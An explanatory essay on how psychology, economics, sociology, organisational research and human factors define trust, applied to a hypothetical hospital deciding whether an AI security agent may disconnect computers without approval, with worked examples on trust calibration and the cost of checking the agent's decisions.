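# Trust in AI systems: definitions from organisational research and other disciplines, and their use in AI security

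## What trust means in different disciplines

Trust is a relation in which one party, the trustor, lets something it cares about depend on another, the trustee, without being sure how the trustee will act. Psychologists, economists, sociologists, political theorists and philosophers have studied trust, mostly between people, and have not agreed on a definition. Their disagreement matters to anyone who must decide how much to leave to an AI system, because advice about "trusting AI" changes with the definition used.

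In a hypothetical hospital, the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks on the hospital's computers and responds to them) receives more alerts than its analysts can read. An AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through software tools instead of only giving answers, already sorts these alerts by urgency. The head of the centre must now decide whether the agent may also disconnect computers from the network without asking anyone.

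Either answer could do serious harm. If the agent has to ask first and the only analyst on the night shift is busy, ransomware can spread from an office computer through the whole hospital and lock its files before anyone approves a response. If the agent doesn't have to ask, it may mistake a software update for an attack and cut off the computer on which a ward's nurses read drug orders. A patient may then get the wrong dose, or none. An attacker who learned how to fool the agent could cause the same outage on purpose. The head of the centre could lose her job and the vendor its contract, but patients, who have no part in the decision, would suffer most.

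In trust research, "vulnerability" means exposure to loss through another party's actions. Security engineers use the same word for a weakness in software, and calling that a "security flaw" avoids confusion. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a trustee that give good reason to trust it. Trust belongs to the trustor, who can place great trust in a trustee that deserves none. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, whatever one's attitude to it. An analyst who dislikes an agent and expects it to fail still relies on it if she leaves it switched on.

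### The definitions

The psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust in 1967 as a person's expectancy that she can rely on another's word, promise or written communication. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) lists this definition alongside six others. *The Meanings of Trust* (McKnight and Chervany) explains that Rotter meant a trait, a general tendency to trust others across situations. In the hospital example, the agent's verdict that a computer is infected is a written communication, and trust in Rotter's sense is the analyst's expectancy that the verdict will prove correct.

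Morton Deutsch had emphasised risk nine years earlier. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) gives his definition in full. A person trusts when she expects an event and the expectation leads her to do something that will hurt her more if the event doesn't happen than it will benefit her if it does. The definition covers events with impersonal causes as well as those caused by people, so it fits the agent without adjustment. The head of the centre trusts the agent in Deutsch's sense if she expects it to isolate only infected computers and grants the permission for that reason, although wrongly isolating one ward would do more harm than rightly isolating one laptop would prevent.

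A comparison of loss with gain invites arithmetic. James Coleman, a sociologist who reasoned like an economist, supplied it in 1990 by treating trust as a bet. His rule, as Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, quotes it, is that a rational person places the bet if the chance of winning, relative to the chance of losing, is greater than the possible loss relative to the possible gain. Write p for the probability that the trustee comes through, G for the gain and L for the loss. The rule is then

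p / (1 − p) > L / G, or equivalently p > L / (L + G).

If the head of the centre estimates that a wrong isolation does nine times as much harm as a right one prevents, the agent must be right more than nine times in ten for the permission to do more good than harm. Deutsch was interested in cases where the loss is larger than the gain, and in those cases p must always exceed one half.

Economists commonly treat trust as a kind of calculation. Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* describes agents who try to keep down the cost of gathering information and who form subjective probabilities about what others will do. Oliver Williamson thought economists should stop calling this trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he discussed Coleman's example of a London merchant bank that lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 over the telephone, without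 a contract, to pay an Amsterdam shipyard. Coleman saw the loan as an act of trust, but Williamson attributed it to the bank knowing the shipowner better than any other lender did and having the best prospect of future business with him. He argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to this explanation and misleads by suggesting that something other than calculation was involved. "Calculative trust is a contradiction in terms," he wrote. He kept the word for personal relationships in which people do not monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and consider the relationship as a whole. By that standard, a head of security who weighs an AI agent's error rates, keeps logs and can withdraw its permission is not trusting the agent.

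Cohen agrees that a bet should not be called trust, but he argues that trust is still possible in business. By his definition, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B's commitment to do it, even if A's reasons for relying on that commitment are calculating. To the extent that A relies on penalties or monitoring instead, A is not trusting B. In the hospital's case, the vendor is the obvious party to make such a commitment, and the more penalty clauses the hospital writes into the contract, the less it trusts the vendor in Cohen's sense.

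Sociologists have been more interested in how trust works across a society than in individual decisions to trust. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000) separates trust from confidence. People out for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the street and hit them; they do not weigh alternatives, and could hardly live if they did. Trust needs a choice, such as whether to buy a particular used car or leave a particular babysitter alone in the apartment. When things go wrong, a person who was merely confident blames something outside herself, while a person who trusted regrets her own decision. The nurses on the ward have confidence, since they never chose the agent and may not know that it exists, whereas the head of the centre trusts it. If the hospital later moved to a product in which nobody could switch the agent off, her trust would turn back into confidence, much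 as Luhmann thought happens to voters who conclude that voting changes nothing.

Luhmann also followed Deutsch in holding that trust arises only where the possible damage may exceed the advantage, since anything else would be a matter of rational calculation. This seems too hasty, because Coleman's inequality also applies when the possible loss is larger than the gain; the odds of success just have to be better. Luhmann's remark that people who refrain from action run no risk also fits the hospital badly, because refusing the permission leaves ransomware more time to spread. He could reply that ransomware is a danger from outside and not a risk of the hospital's own making. But his own test is whether people would regret their decision, and a head of security would surely regret turning down a tool that would have stopped an attack.

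In 1986, Lynne Zucker identified three sources of trust: identity (who the parties are), process (their past dealings) and institutions, which can substitute for the other two. For example, a hospital that has never dealt with the vendor might still grant the permission because a regulator has approved the product. McKnight and Chervany give another example, banking regulations, which customers can rely on without knowing anything about the banker.

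In political theory, Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition is close to the economists', and Williamson quoted it as an example of what he objected to. Gambetta defines trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action. For him, to trust someone is to put that probability high enough to consider cooperating. The head of the centre, for instance, might put the probability that the agent will isolate the right computer at 97 per cent. Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) calls this kind of account opaque and argues that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals. Two analysts at the hospital may both say 97 per cent, one because she doubts the agent's grasp of old medical devices and the other because she worries about what an attacker could feed it. New test results on old devices should then change the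 first analyst's estimate but not the second's.

Russell Hardin considered the trustee's motives as well as the probability. He explains trust as "encapsulated interest" in a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. On this account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, and so "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A vendor that hopes for a renewed contract has such a reason to keep the wards online. The agent does not obviously have one, and Hardin would probably not have spoken of trusting it. He wrote that he did not trust the sun to rise each day, beyond having great confidence that it would. Marek Kohn cites this remark in a book that InterPARES Trust also excerpts, along with some theorists' view that trust applies to agents with intentions, and confidence to things and processes.

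Lawrence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's sort is nothing more than knowledge and power. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies considerably, but the objection has some force in the hospital example. If the vendor behaves well only because the hospital is its largest customer and could ruin it by leaving, "leverage" describes the situation better than "trust".

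The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 article writers on trust still cite, made goodwill central. In the phrase Lewicki and colleagues quote, trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The head of the centre can trust the vendor's engineers in this sense, because they could be callous about her patients but she expects that they are not. To trust the agent in the same sense, she would have to suppose it capable of goodwill. It is disputed whether any AI system is capable of that, or could betray anyone by failing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is. Faulkner, in *The Problem of Trust*, starts from acts of reliance, such as leaving a closed diary where a partner will see it, or not asking for a second quote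 when a mechanic finds a lot wrong with the car.

### Belief, intention or act

Most of these definitions have a common core. All seven that McGrath and colleagues tabulate include an expectation and a good outcome for the trustor, and five include risk or vulnerability (Rotter's does not). In plainer terms, the trustor is uncertain, depends on the trustee and has something to lose. If any of these conditions were missing, the hospital's problem would disappear. The hospital would not need to trust an agent that could never err, one whose every isolation an analyst checked before it took effect, or one that ran only on spare machines in a test room.

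There is little agreement beyond this core. McKnight and Chervany reviewed sixty articles and books from management, the social sciences and psychology, and found that writers most often define trust as an expectancy or belief, though a large number define it as a behaviour. Thirty-six of the sixty works used more than one kind of definition. Half of them tied trust to particular qualities of the trustee, which McKnight and Chervany grouped under sixteen headings. Benevolence or concern came up fourteen times, competence and good intentions ten times each, and honesty seven times.

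Some of this variety is harmless, because different situations call for different qualities. In McKnight and Chervany's example, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis does not much care whether the doctor works for money or out of kindness. The doctor's motives start to matter when there are two possible treatments and the doctor earns more from one of them. Similarly, the hospital mostly needs the vendor to be good at spotting infections, but the vendor's motives start to matter if it charges extra for letting the agent act alone and also advises the hospital on whether to allow it.

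Researchers disagree about whether trust is a belief, an intention or an act. Robbins (2016), in *What is Trust?*, defines it as a belief about the other's trustworthiness, separate from the decision to take a risk. The organisational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, and later Denise Rousseau and colleagues, define it as a willingness or intention to be vulnerable. Researchers in what Lewicki and colleagues call the behavioural tradition look for trust in what people do, usually in laboratory games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They count a cooperative move as trust, but Lewicki and colleagues point out that players also change their moves by mistake or out of boredom.

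In the hospital, belief, willingness to depend and actual reliance may not occur together. The head of the centre may believe that the agent is right 97 times in 100 but be unwilling to grant the permission, because one of the three computers it gets wrong might be in intensive care. Or she may be willing to grant it but hold back because the hospital's insurer forbids it. Or the permission may go live although she neither believes in the agent nor wants to depend on it, because the night shift is two people short and management has ordered it. A researcher who asked her what she believes would find trust in the first two cases, while one who read the agent's settings would find it only in the third.

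People who advise organisations about AI disagree about the role of trust. Organisational researchers would have people accept vulnerability to an AI agent if they have good reasons to. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want people's trust to match how reliably the agent does the particular task. Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the security policy, whether or not it deserves trust. They try to have as few such components as possible, so they would begin by reducing what the agent can damage. Others in cybersecurity would leave trust out of the decision and instead limit what the agent may do, monitor what it does, and make its permissions quick to revoke.

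## Trust as willingness to be vulnerable: the view from organisational research

Organisational researchers study trust largely because people at work have to depend on colleagues they can't watch all day. Most start from the definition and model in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). American firms at the time were handing work to self-managed teams, and one survey cited in the paper found that 27 per cent of companies were doing so in some part of the business. Managers can't observe such teams directly, so they have to rely on trust instead of supervision.

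Mayer and colleagues also criticised existing research for failing to separate trust from its causes and results, and for often leaving it unclear who was trusting whom. The head of the hospital's security operations centre needs the same distinctions. She can't check each of the agent's decisions in advance and still benefit from its speed, so she has to work out what she thinks of the agent, how much she is prepared to leave to it, and what she will actually let it do.

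### The definition

Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

Because trust is a willingness, it can exist before anyone acts on it. If the head of the centre decides on Friday that she is willing to be vulnerable to the agent but doesn't change its settings until Monday, she trusts it all weekend without taking any risk. Mayer and colleagues regard vulnerability as the critical element their definition adds to Gambetta's, which mentions only a probability.

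Trust requires an identifiable other party that the trustor sees as acting of its own volition. An AI agent may or may not be able to meet this second condition. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the rain. The risk doesn't involve trust in meteorologists either, because they forecast the weather but don't control it. Trust also involves expecting a particular action, so the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are trusted to do.

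Under the phrase about monitoring and control, a trustor may be able to monitor the trustee, but her willingness to be vulnerable must not depend on monitoring or control. The head of the centre can therefore trust an agent even if she could read its every log. But if she would let the agent isolate computers only because an analyst can reverse any isolation within a minute, she is relying on the analyst as a substitute for trust in the agent.

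Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She appears to trust him, but she believes she is taking very little risk. Mayer and colleagues add that someone who can't leave a Prisoner's Dilemma may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to trust.

They separate trust from confidence in Luhmann's way, by requiring that the trustor has recognised a risk and accepted it.

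Predictability is harder to tell apart from trust, because a trustor does need some idea of what the trustee will do. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict how he will react to bad news, so nobody brings him any. Software can also be predictable without being trusted. If an agent isolates every computer that runs an unfamiliar program, and the hospital's X-ray machines run several, the head of the centre knows the agent would isolate those machines and refuses it permission.

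The example shows that predictability is not sufficient for trust. It doesn't settle whether predictably good behaviour would be sufficient, which is closer to what the hospital wants from an agent. Mayer and colleagues answer that good behaviour may be predictable only because an outside control enforces it, and that a person might be unwilling to be vulnerable without that control. This is a fair point about an employee who behaves well under a strict manager, but it applies less to an agent that would isolate the same computers whether or not anyone was watching.

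### How the model works

In the model, people differ in their propensity to trust even before they know anything about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues treat this propensity as a stable trait and trace it to personality, experience and culture. Rotter had already measured it with questionnaire items on, for example, whether parents usually keep their promises. Two heads of security who have read only the same vendor's brochure may therefore trust its agent to different degrees. At the extremes, some people repeatedly trust where most others see no grounds for it, and some hardly ever trust.

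Information about the trustee then shapes the trustor's view of its trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues list the sources of trust named in twenty-three earlier works, which each gave between one and ten. They reduce the list to ability, benevolence and integrity, and note in a footnote that Aristotle thought a speaker's credibility rested on much the same qualities.

Ability is a set of skills that gives the trustee influence in a specific domain. A skilled technical analyst may be the wrong person to phone an important customer, and an agent that recognises infected office laptops may be bad at recognising infections in the computers inside infusion pumps.

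Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. A vendor shows some benevolence if it talks the hospital out of an expensive feature the hospital doesn't need, but none if it sends engineers on a Sunday because the contract demands it.

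Integrity means that the trustee holds to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A vendor that openly pursued profit at any cost would be consistent and candid, but a hospital would be unlikely to think it had integrity, because the hospital would not accept that principle.

In the model, all three are perceptions, so the head of the centre will put little trust in an excellent agent if she believes it is mediocre, and may put a lot in a mediocre one if a salesman convinces her it is excellent. Mayer and colleagues use the mentor to show that the three also vary independently. If he is able and honest but has no attachment to the junior colleague, he may use what she tells him about her mistakes to benefit the company at her expense. If he is fond of her but doesn't understand how the company works, he may damage her career while trying to help it.

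Mayer and colleagues offer no formula for combining the three qualities. They discuss a manager who treats other people badly but has been consistently generous to one employee. She has every reason to believe in his goodwill towards her but may still wonder how long it will be until he betrays her too. They think her trust in him depends partly on her propensity to trust, and they leave later research to find out how low any one quality can fall before trust disappears. Without a formula, the model is hard to refute, because almost any pattern of trust fits some set of weights for the qualities.

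They predict that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because a trustor can learn about it from third parties before she has had any dealings with the trustee. Benevolence becomes apparent only as the relationship develops. A hospital choosing a new vendor, for example, would ask other hospitals whether the firm keeps its word. Schoorman has since observed that the weights also depend on roles, with American audiences usually putting ability first when they judge their subordinates and integrity first when they judge their supervisors. An agent that sorts alerts does a junior analyst's job, so the head of the centre would probably care mostly about its ability.

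The trustor next compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation. In the model, perceived risk covers the possible gains and losses and how likely they are, but leaves out her beliefs about this particular trustee, which are already counted under trust. A senior manager at eBay once told a group of executives that the company had solved its trust problem by refunding dissatisfied buyers immediately. Schoorman thought eBay had removed the buyers' financial risk and so made trust unnecessary.

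If T stands for trust and R for perceived risk, the trustor goes ahead when

T > R

and holds back when R is greater. Going ahead is what Mayer and colleagues call risk taking in the relationship, the act as distinct from the willingness. A supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account is taking such a risk.

The head of the centre might apply this rule to three actions the agent could take. For simplicity, all three depend on the same skill, telling a real attack from a false alarm, and her trust in the agent is 6 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. She rates the risk of summarising an alert at 1, because a bad summary would usually waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. She rates isolating a workstation at 5, because a ward might have to share its one remaining computer for an hour. She rates shutting down the medication system at 9, because every ward would have to go back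 to paper and some patients would miss doses. She therefore lets the agent summarise alerts and isolate workstations, but leaves the shutdown to her own staff.

Her trust is the same in all three decisions. A colleague who heard about only one of them might misjudge it, concluding from the summaries that she trusts the agent completely, or from the medication system that she doesn't trust it at all. Her answers could also change while her trust stayed the same. If ransomware were already spreading through the pharmacy's servers, leaving the medication system running might be more dangerous than stopping it. The risk of a shutdown might then fall to 4, and her trust of 6 would be enough.

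The invented scale hides the fact that Mayer and colleagues give no common unit for trust and risk. Coleman's rule has one, since the probability p and the fraction L / (L + G) both lie between 0 and 1. Treating T as the probability and R as the fraction would make Mayer and colleagues' rule equally exact, but it would turn trust back into the subjective probability that they wanted to improve on. The word "willingness" also seems odd if the head of the centre is willing to be vulnerable to the agent but unwilling to let it shut down the medication system. The rule makes most sense if trust works like a credit limit and sets the largest risk that the trustor would take with this trustee on this kind of task.

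The outcome then affects how the trustor perceives the trustee. According to Mayer and colleagues, the trustor first decides what the outcome shows about the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, whereas some earlier researchers had assumed that good outcomes raise trust directly and bad ones lower it. The same accident can therefore have quite different effects. Suppose the agent wrongly cuts off a ward's computer. If it mistook a software update for an attack, the head of the centre will lower her estimate of its ability. If the vendor had known about the fault for months and kept quiet, she will also doubt the vendor's integrity and everything else it has told her. According to Schoorman, relationships usually survive when someone turns out to be less able than expected, but seldom when he turns out not to care.

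A trustor gets feedback only after taking a first risk, which Mayer and colleagues admit may resemble blind faith. An employee, for example, may have to make herself vulnerable to a manager to find out how he treats vulnerable people. They also warn that strict controls can stop trust from growing, because the trustor attributes the trustee's good behaviour to the controls. This warning seems to apply more to the vendor than to the agent. If analysts have to approve each isolation for six months, the head of the centre will learn a good deal about the agent's ability from the isolations it proposed, but less about how the vendor behaves when no customer is checking.

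### Willingness and expectation

In *Not so different after all* (1998), Denise Rousseau and three colleagues looked for common ground between the disciplines. They defined trust as a psychological state in which someone intends "to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. Some writers had described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and others as confident, positive expectations, but Rousseau and her colleagues held that both descriptions meant the same thing.

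Schoorman objects that expectations and the willingness to be vulnerable are different things, and that combining them has made the research less precise. The head of the centre who expects the agent to be right 97 times in 100, but still won't depend on it, has the expectation without the willingness. Fulmer and Gelfand, who reviewed the field in 2012, asked researchers to state whether their definition emphasises expectations, vulnerability, both or neither.

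The choice of definition also affects what distrust is. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis addressed this in their 2007 review of research that followed their model. On their definition, trust is zero when someone is completely unwilling to be vulnerable, and distrust needs no separate concept. If trust is defined as an expectation, however, it can be negative. One analyst may never have heard of the vendor, while another is convinced that it hides its failures. Neither will depend on the agent, so both score zero for willingness, but a good test report might win over the first analyst and would probably make the second suspicious of the report. Mayer and colleagues can explain this difference, but only by looking at the perceptions that make each analyst unwilling.

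Jason Colquitt, Brent Scott and Jeffery LePine tested the model in 2007 by pooling 132 independent samples from earlier research. After correction for measurement error, perceived ability, benevolence and integrity each correlated with trust at between 0.6 and 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Each also had its own effect on trust with the other two held constant. Trust correlated with risk taking at about 0.4. This is substantial for research on behaviour at work, but it leaves most of the variation in risk taking unexplained, as one would expect if people also weigh the situation. Consistent with this, a later meta-analysis by Breuer, Hüffmeier and Hertel found that trust mattered more to team results when teams perceived high risk than when they perceived little.

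Colquitt, Scott and LePine found that perceived trustworthiness and propensity still predicted behaviour after they had allowed for trust. This goes against the model, in which both should affect behaviour only through trust. They also found much the same pattern whether a study had measured willingness or expectations, which weakens Schoorman's objection, since it means the two usually go together among colleagues. The trustees in these studies were people, mostly leaders and co-workers, so we can't simply apply the figures to an AI agent. Expectation and willingness are likely to diverge when the trustee is an agent with an excellent record and access to the medication system.

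### Which vulnerability counts

Researchers have written far less about vulnerability than about the willingness to accept it. In *Integrating focal vulnerability into trust research*, Hamm, Möllering and Darcy (2024) try to specify which vulnerability a trustor is willing to accept. Anyone is vulnerable to harm in countless ways. They define focal vulnerability as the part of this vulnerability that the trustor perceives, that arises from the relationship, and that is on her mind when she assesses her trust.

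A wrongly isolated ward is part of the head of the centre's focal vulnerability if she has it in mind when she decides. A power cut is not, because it has nothing to do with the agent or the vendor. A trick that attackers have found for fooling the agent is also excluded if she has never heard of it, even though it may be the largest danger the hospital faces. Hamm and colleagues would measure how focal vulnerability varies by asking how strongly people experience "felt vulnerability", an unpleasant awareness that they could come to harm.

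Schoorman, Ballinger and Sharma welcomed the idea in *The big circle (conceptual space) of vulnerability* (2025). They stressed two features they consider common to vulnerability in trust: it is relational and volitional, meaning that the trustor chooses it. *Why Vulnerability Matters for Trust in Organizations* (2026), a summary from their business school, the Mitch Daniels School of Management, contrasts chosen vulnerability with exposure to natural disasters or public health risks, which people have no say in, and links trust primarily to the chosen kind.

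They also want researchers to pay more attention to how vulnerability changes over time. Suppose the head of the centre signs the permission on Monday, and on Wednesday the agent isolates a laptop for reasons that nobody can follow. She feels far more exposed than on Monday, although the permission is the same. She is also trusting the vendor to do several things, such as protect the hospital's network records and report the agent's failures honestly, and she may feel secure about one and anxious about another. A single questionnaire on the day she signs would miss both the change over time and the differences between these kinds of trust.

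*Smart Tech is all Around us*, by Weibel, Schafheitle and van der Werff, proposes that systems which turn work into data can produce small, erratic surprises that remind employees how vulnerable they are, and that employees then start to think deliberately about trust they had taken for granted. For example, a nurse whose screen goes blank for a minute may ask for the first time what controls it. The proposal is theoretical, but it describes a plausible way for people to move from what Luhmann called confidence to either trust or a refusal to trust.

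*Trust and Vulnerability in the Cybersecurity Context* describes how a cyberattack makes an organisation's members aware of their vulnerability to an exploiter they can't see. *Shaken to the core* (Searle, Renaud and van der Werff, 2024) reports that the advice organisations get at such times concentrates on security flaws and seldom covers the changing vulnerabilities of the people involved. The attacker doesn't fit easily into a model with one trustor and one trustee. The hospital didn't choose to be vulnerable to him and wouldn't recognise any relationship with him, but it may have given him a new way in when it gave the agent power over its network.

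*Toward a fuller picture of vulnerability in trust relationships* (2026), an entry for the *Encyclopedia of Trust*, covers such cases. A decision to trust creates vulnerability that the trustor accepts and that depends on what the trustee does, but it can also create vulnerability that she never willed or that doesn't depend on the trustee's conduct. The entry calls these further vulnerabilities "collateral" and "surplus". Schoorman and his co-authors were describing the vulnerability that makes a decision an act of trust, so the entry adds to their account without contradicting it. A hospital ought to identify the further vulnerabilities before it grants the permission.

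### From colleagues to AI systems

*A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) applies Rousseau's organisational definition to AI by allowing the trustee to be an AI system. Lockey and colleagues insist that trust needs good reasons, since accepting vulnerability without them is only hope or blind faith. They list reasons that suit machines, in that the trustor may expect the system to be functional, reliable, predictable and helpful. This avoids attributing benevolence to software, but it gives predictability a larger role than Mayer and colleagues allowed.

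Lockey and colleagues reviewed 102 publications on what leads people to trust AI, and grouped them around five features of AI that make trust difficult. They then described how each feature makes people vulnerable, including "domain experts" and "end users". Domain experts are professionals who work with the system, such as doctors who use a diagnostic tool. End users are people directly affected by its output, whether or not they use the system themselves. In the hospital, the analysts are domain experts and the patients are end users.

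| Feature of AI | Domain experts | End users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | Difficulty explaining and overseeing output; misleading explanations | Difficulty understanding decisions about them; loss of meaningful consent | Concentration of knowledge and power |
| Errors and unreliability | Accountability for mistakes and unfairness; legal and reputational risk | Harmful or discriminatory outcomes | Entrenched inequality; large-scale harm to particular groups |
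| Automation | Over-reliance; loss of skills, oversight, professional identity or work | Loss of dignity and of human contact | Mass unemployment and deskilling; cascading failures |
| Human-like design | Over-reliance | Manipulation; over-sharing of information | Effects on human connection and identity |
| Mass collection of data | Accountability for privacy and for the use of data | Loss of privacy and of control over personal data | Mass surveillance; loss of the right to privacy |

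The same event can harm the groups in different ways. If the agent isolates the wrong computer, the analyst on duty may have to justify a decision she didn't make and can't explain, while a patient may get the wrong dose. An explanation of the agent's reasoning would help the analyst a great deal but would be of little use to the patient. Most of the research that Lockey and colleagues found had looked at a single group, usually in an experiment, so it gives little indication of what happens when the people who run a system trust it but the people affected by its errors don't.

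The patients are a problem for the whole organisational account because, unlike the head of the centre, they did not choose to rely on the agent. If trust requires choosing to be vulnerable, they are exposed to the agent but neither trust nor distrust it. We cannot tell from the absence of complaints whether they are willing to be vulnerable.

Choosing the hospital is not the same as choosing to be vulnerable to the agent. A woman who picks this hospital for a planned operation trusts it, and her exposure to the agent is then one of the unwilled vulnerabilities that the encyclopedia entry describes. But she is unlikely to know that the agent exists, so it is not part of her focal vulnerability in Hamm and colleagues' sense. A man who arrives unconscious in an ambulance has not chosen the hospital at all.

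Asking patients for consent would do little to repair this. Lockey and colleagues warn that end users may lose the ability to consent meaningfully when they can't understand how a system reaches its decisions. Their example is car insurance, where companies reportedly use thousands of details about a customer, including whether she drinks tap or bottled water. A patient in pain is in no better position to assess software that guards a network. The hospital also couldn't easily respect a patient's refusal, because the agent disconnects a computer for everyone whose care depends on it.

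Comparing trust with perceived risk doesn't protect patients either, because the trust and the perception of risk both belong to the head of the centre. Harm to patients counts only as far as she foresees it and gives it weight, and she might give more weight to losing her job than to a small chance of injury to someone she will never meet. Mayer and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their model, which covers one trustor's trust in one trustee, and they never offered it as a test of whether the trustor is entitled to take risks with other people's safety.

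Schoorman doubts that most Americans can be said to trust the Supreme Court, since they have almost no relationship with it and no choice about being subject to its rulings. They can judge its legitimacy, meaning whether its authority is proper and just. Someone deciding whether to have cancer surgery at the Mayo Clinic does have a choice, and so can trust it. This distinction suggests that the hospital would do better to ask whether patients who had no choice about the agent could accept the arrangement as legitimate. That means asking who approved the permission, whether anyone spoke for patients at the time, and whether the hospital tells people harmed by a wrong isolation. Lockey and colleagues cite a national survey in which the belief that AI regulation was adequate was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. Patients who can't inspect the agent can still form a view about whether someone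 responsible has inspected it.

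## Trust as an attitude that should match the system's reliability

Human-factors researchers became interested in trust because people were relying on machines in the wrong situations. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and didn't take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship, didn't intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See trace such failures partly to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may mean reducing users' trust.

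### Attitude and willingness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and vulnerability. Their "agent" can be a machine or a person.

Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein proposed: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The head of the hospital's security operations centre may believe that the agent judged 970 of its last 1,000 alerts correctly. This and other impressions lead her to feel that it will help keep the wards running, which is trust in Lee and See's sense. She then intends to let it isolate computers, and finally changes its settings to allow this, which is reliance. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which belongs with the intention, one step after the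 attitude. Lee and See separate the steps because an analyst's workload, or his confidence in his own judgement, can change what he does without changing his trust.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, combine the two definitions in one model. A person weighs her attitude to the system against the risk she perceives to decide whether to be vulnerable to it. Perceived risk includes what she expects to happen if she doesn't use the system, so she can judge the system accurately and still make the wrong decision. Suppose the head of the centre knows the agent's error rate exactly but greatly overestimates how fast her night shift can stop ransomware by hand. She will refuse a permission she should have granted, and better information about the agent won't change her mind. For this reason, Wisniewski and colleagues call trust appropriate when a person makes the decision that the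 actual risks support, whereas Lee and See compare her trust with the system's capabilities.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and undertrust falls short of them. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word that other researchers use for something else.)

Trust can match a system's reliability on average and still be misleading. If a bad update cuts the agent's accuracy from 97 to 70 per cent and an analyst's trust falls only from 8 to 7.5 out of 10, her trust has poor resolution, meaning that it changes little when capability changes a lot. Trust should also be specific to the function and the time, because the agent's ability varies with both. On the night the hospital replaces its network equipment, the agent will process a lot of unfamiliar traffic, so the analyst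 should trust it less until the work is over.

Lee and See write that trust can draw on information about a system's performance, process and purpose, which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model. Performance is what the system has done so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and it replaces benevolence because automation has no intentions of its own. Purpose can matter even when performance looks excellent. An agent may have a fine record in insurance offices, but its designers may never have considered hospital networks, where switching off a computer can stop a patient's treatment.

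This information is harder to gather for some tasks than for others. Analysts can see how well the agent sorts alerts even if they ignore its ranking, but they can't see how well it isolates computers until they let it try. Undertrust can therefore sustain itself, because an unused system produces no record that might raise trust. Trust also lags behind changes in reliability. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault affected trust most strongly at once and less over time, and trust took time to recover after a repair.

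Lee and See therefore advise designers to show a system's past performance and how it varied with the situation. They also advise making the system simple enough for its users to understand, and think a less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one whose users can't tell when to rely on it. They would give automation, rather than people, the final authority over some decisions that people have too little time to make. Ransomware spreading at night may be such a case.

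### When a check is worth its cost

Even people with well-calibrated trust have to decide how closely to watch a machine. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that operators who monitor imperfectly may be doing the right thing, because monitoring takes time and attention, which they must balance against the probability of failure.

Suppose that checking one of the agent's decisions takes $15 worth of an analyst's time, that a wrong decision costs the hospital $5,000, and that a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If e is the agent's error rate, a check saves e × 0.8 × $5,000 on average. It pays when

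e × 0.8 × $5,000 > $15, or equivalently e > 0.375%.

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a $15 check prevents an average of $40 in losses, so the analysts should check. At 0.2 per cent it prevents only $8, less than it costs, so the hospital would do better to accept the occasional $5,000 mistake.

These figures also show the cost of poor calibration. If the true rate is 1 per cent and the head of the centre believes it is 0.2 per cent, she drops the checks and loses $25 per decision. If the true rate is 0.2 per cent and she believes it is 1 per cent, she keeps the checks and wastes $7 per decision. But if she believes the rate is 2 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, she loses nothing, because she would check either way. A precise estimate therefore matters most when the rate is close to the point at which she would change her decision.

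Relying on a single error rate for the whole agent can also be expensive. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 decisions concern office laptops, where the agent errs 0.2 per cent of the time, and the other 100 concern medical devices, where it errs 3 per cent of the time. At the overall error rate of 0.48 per cent, checking every decision saves a net $4,200, but checking only those about medical devices saves $10,500.

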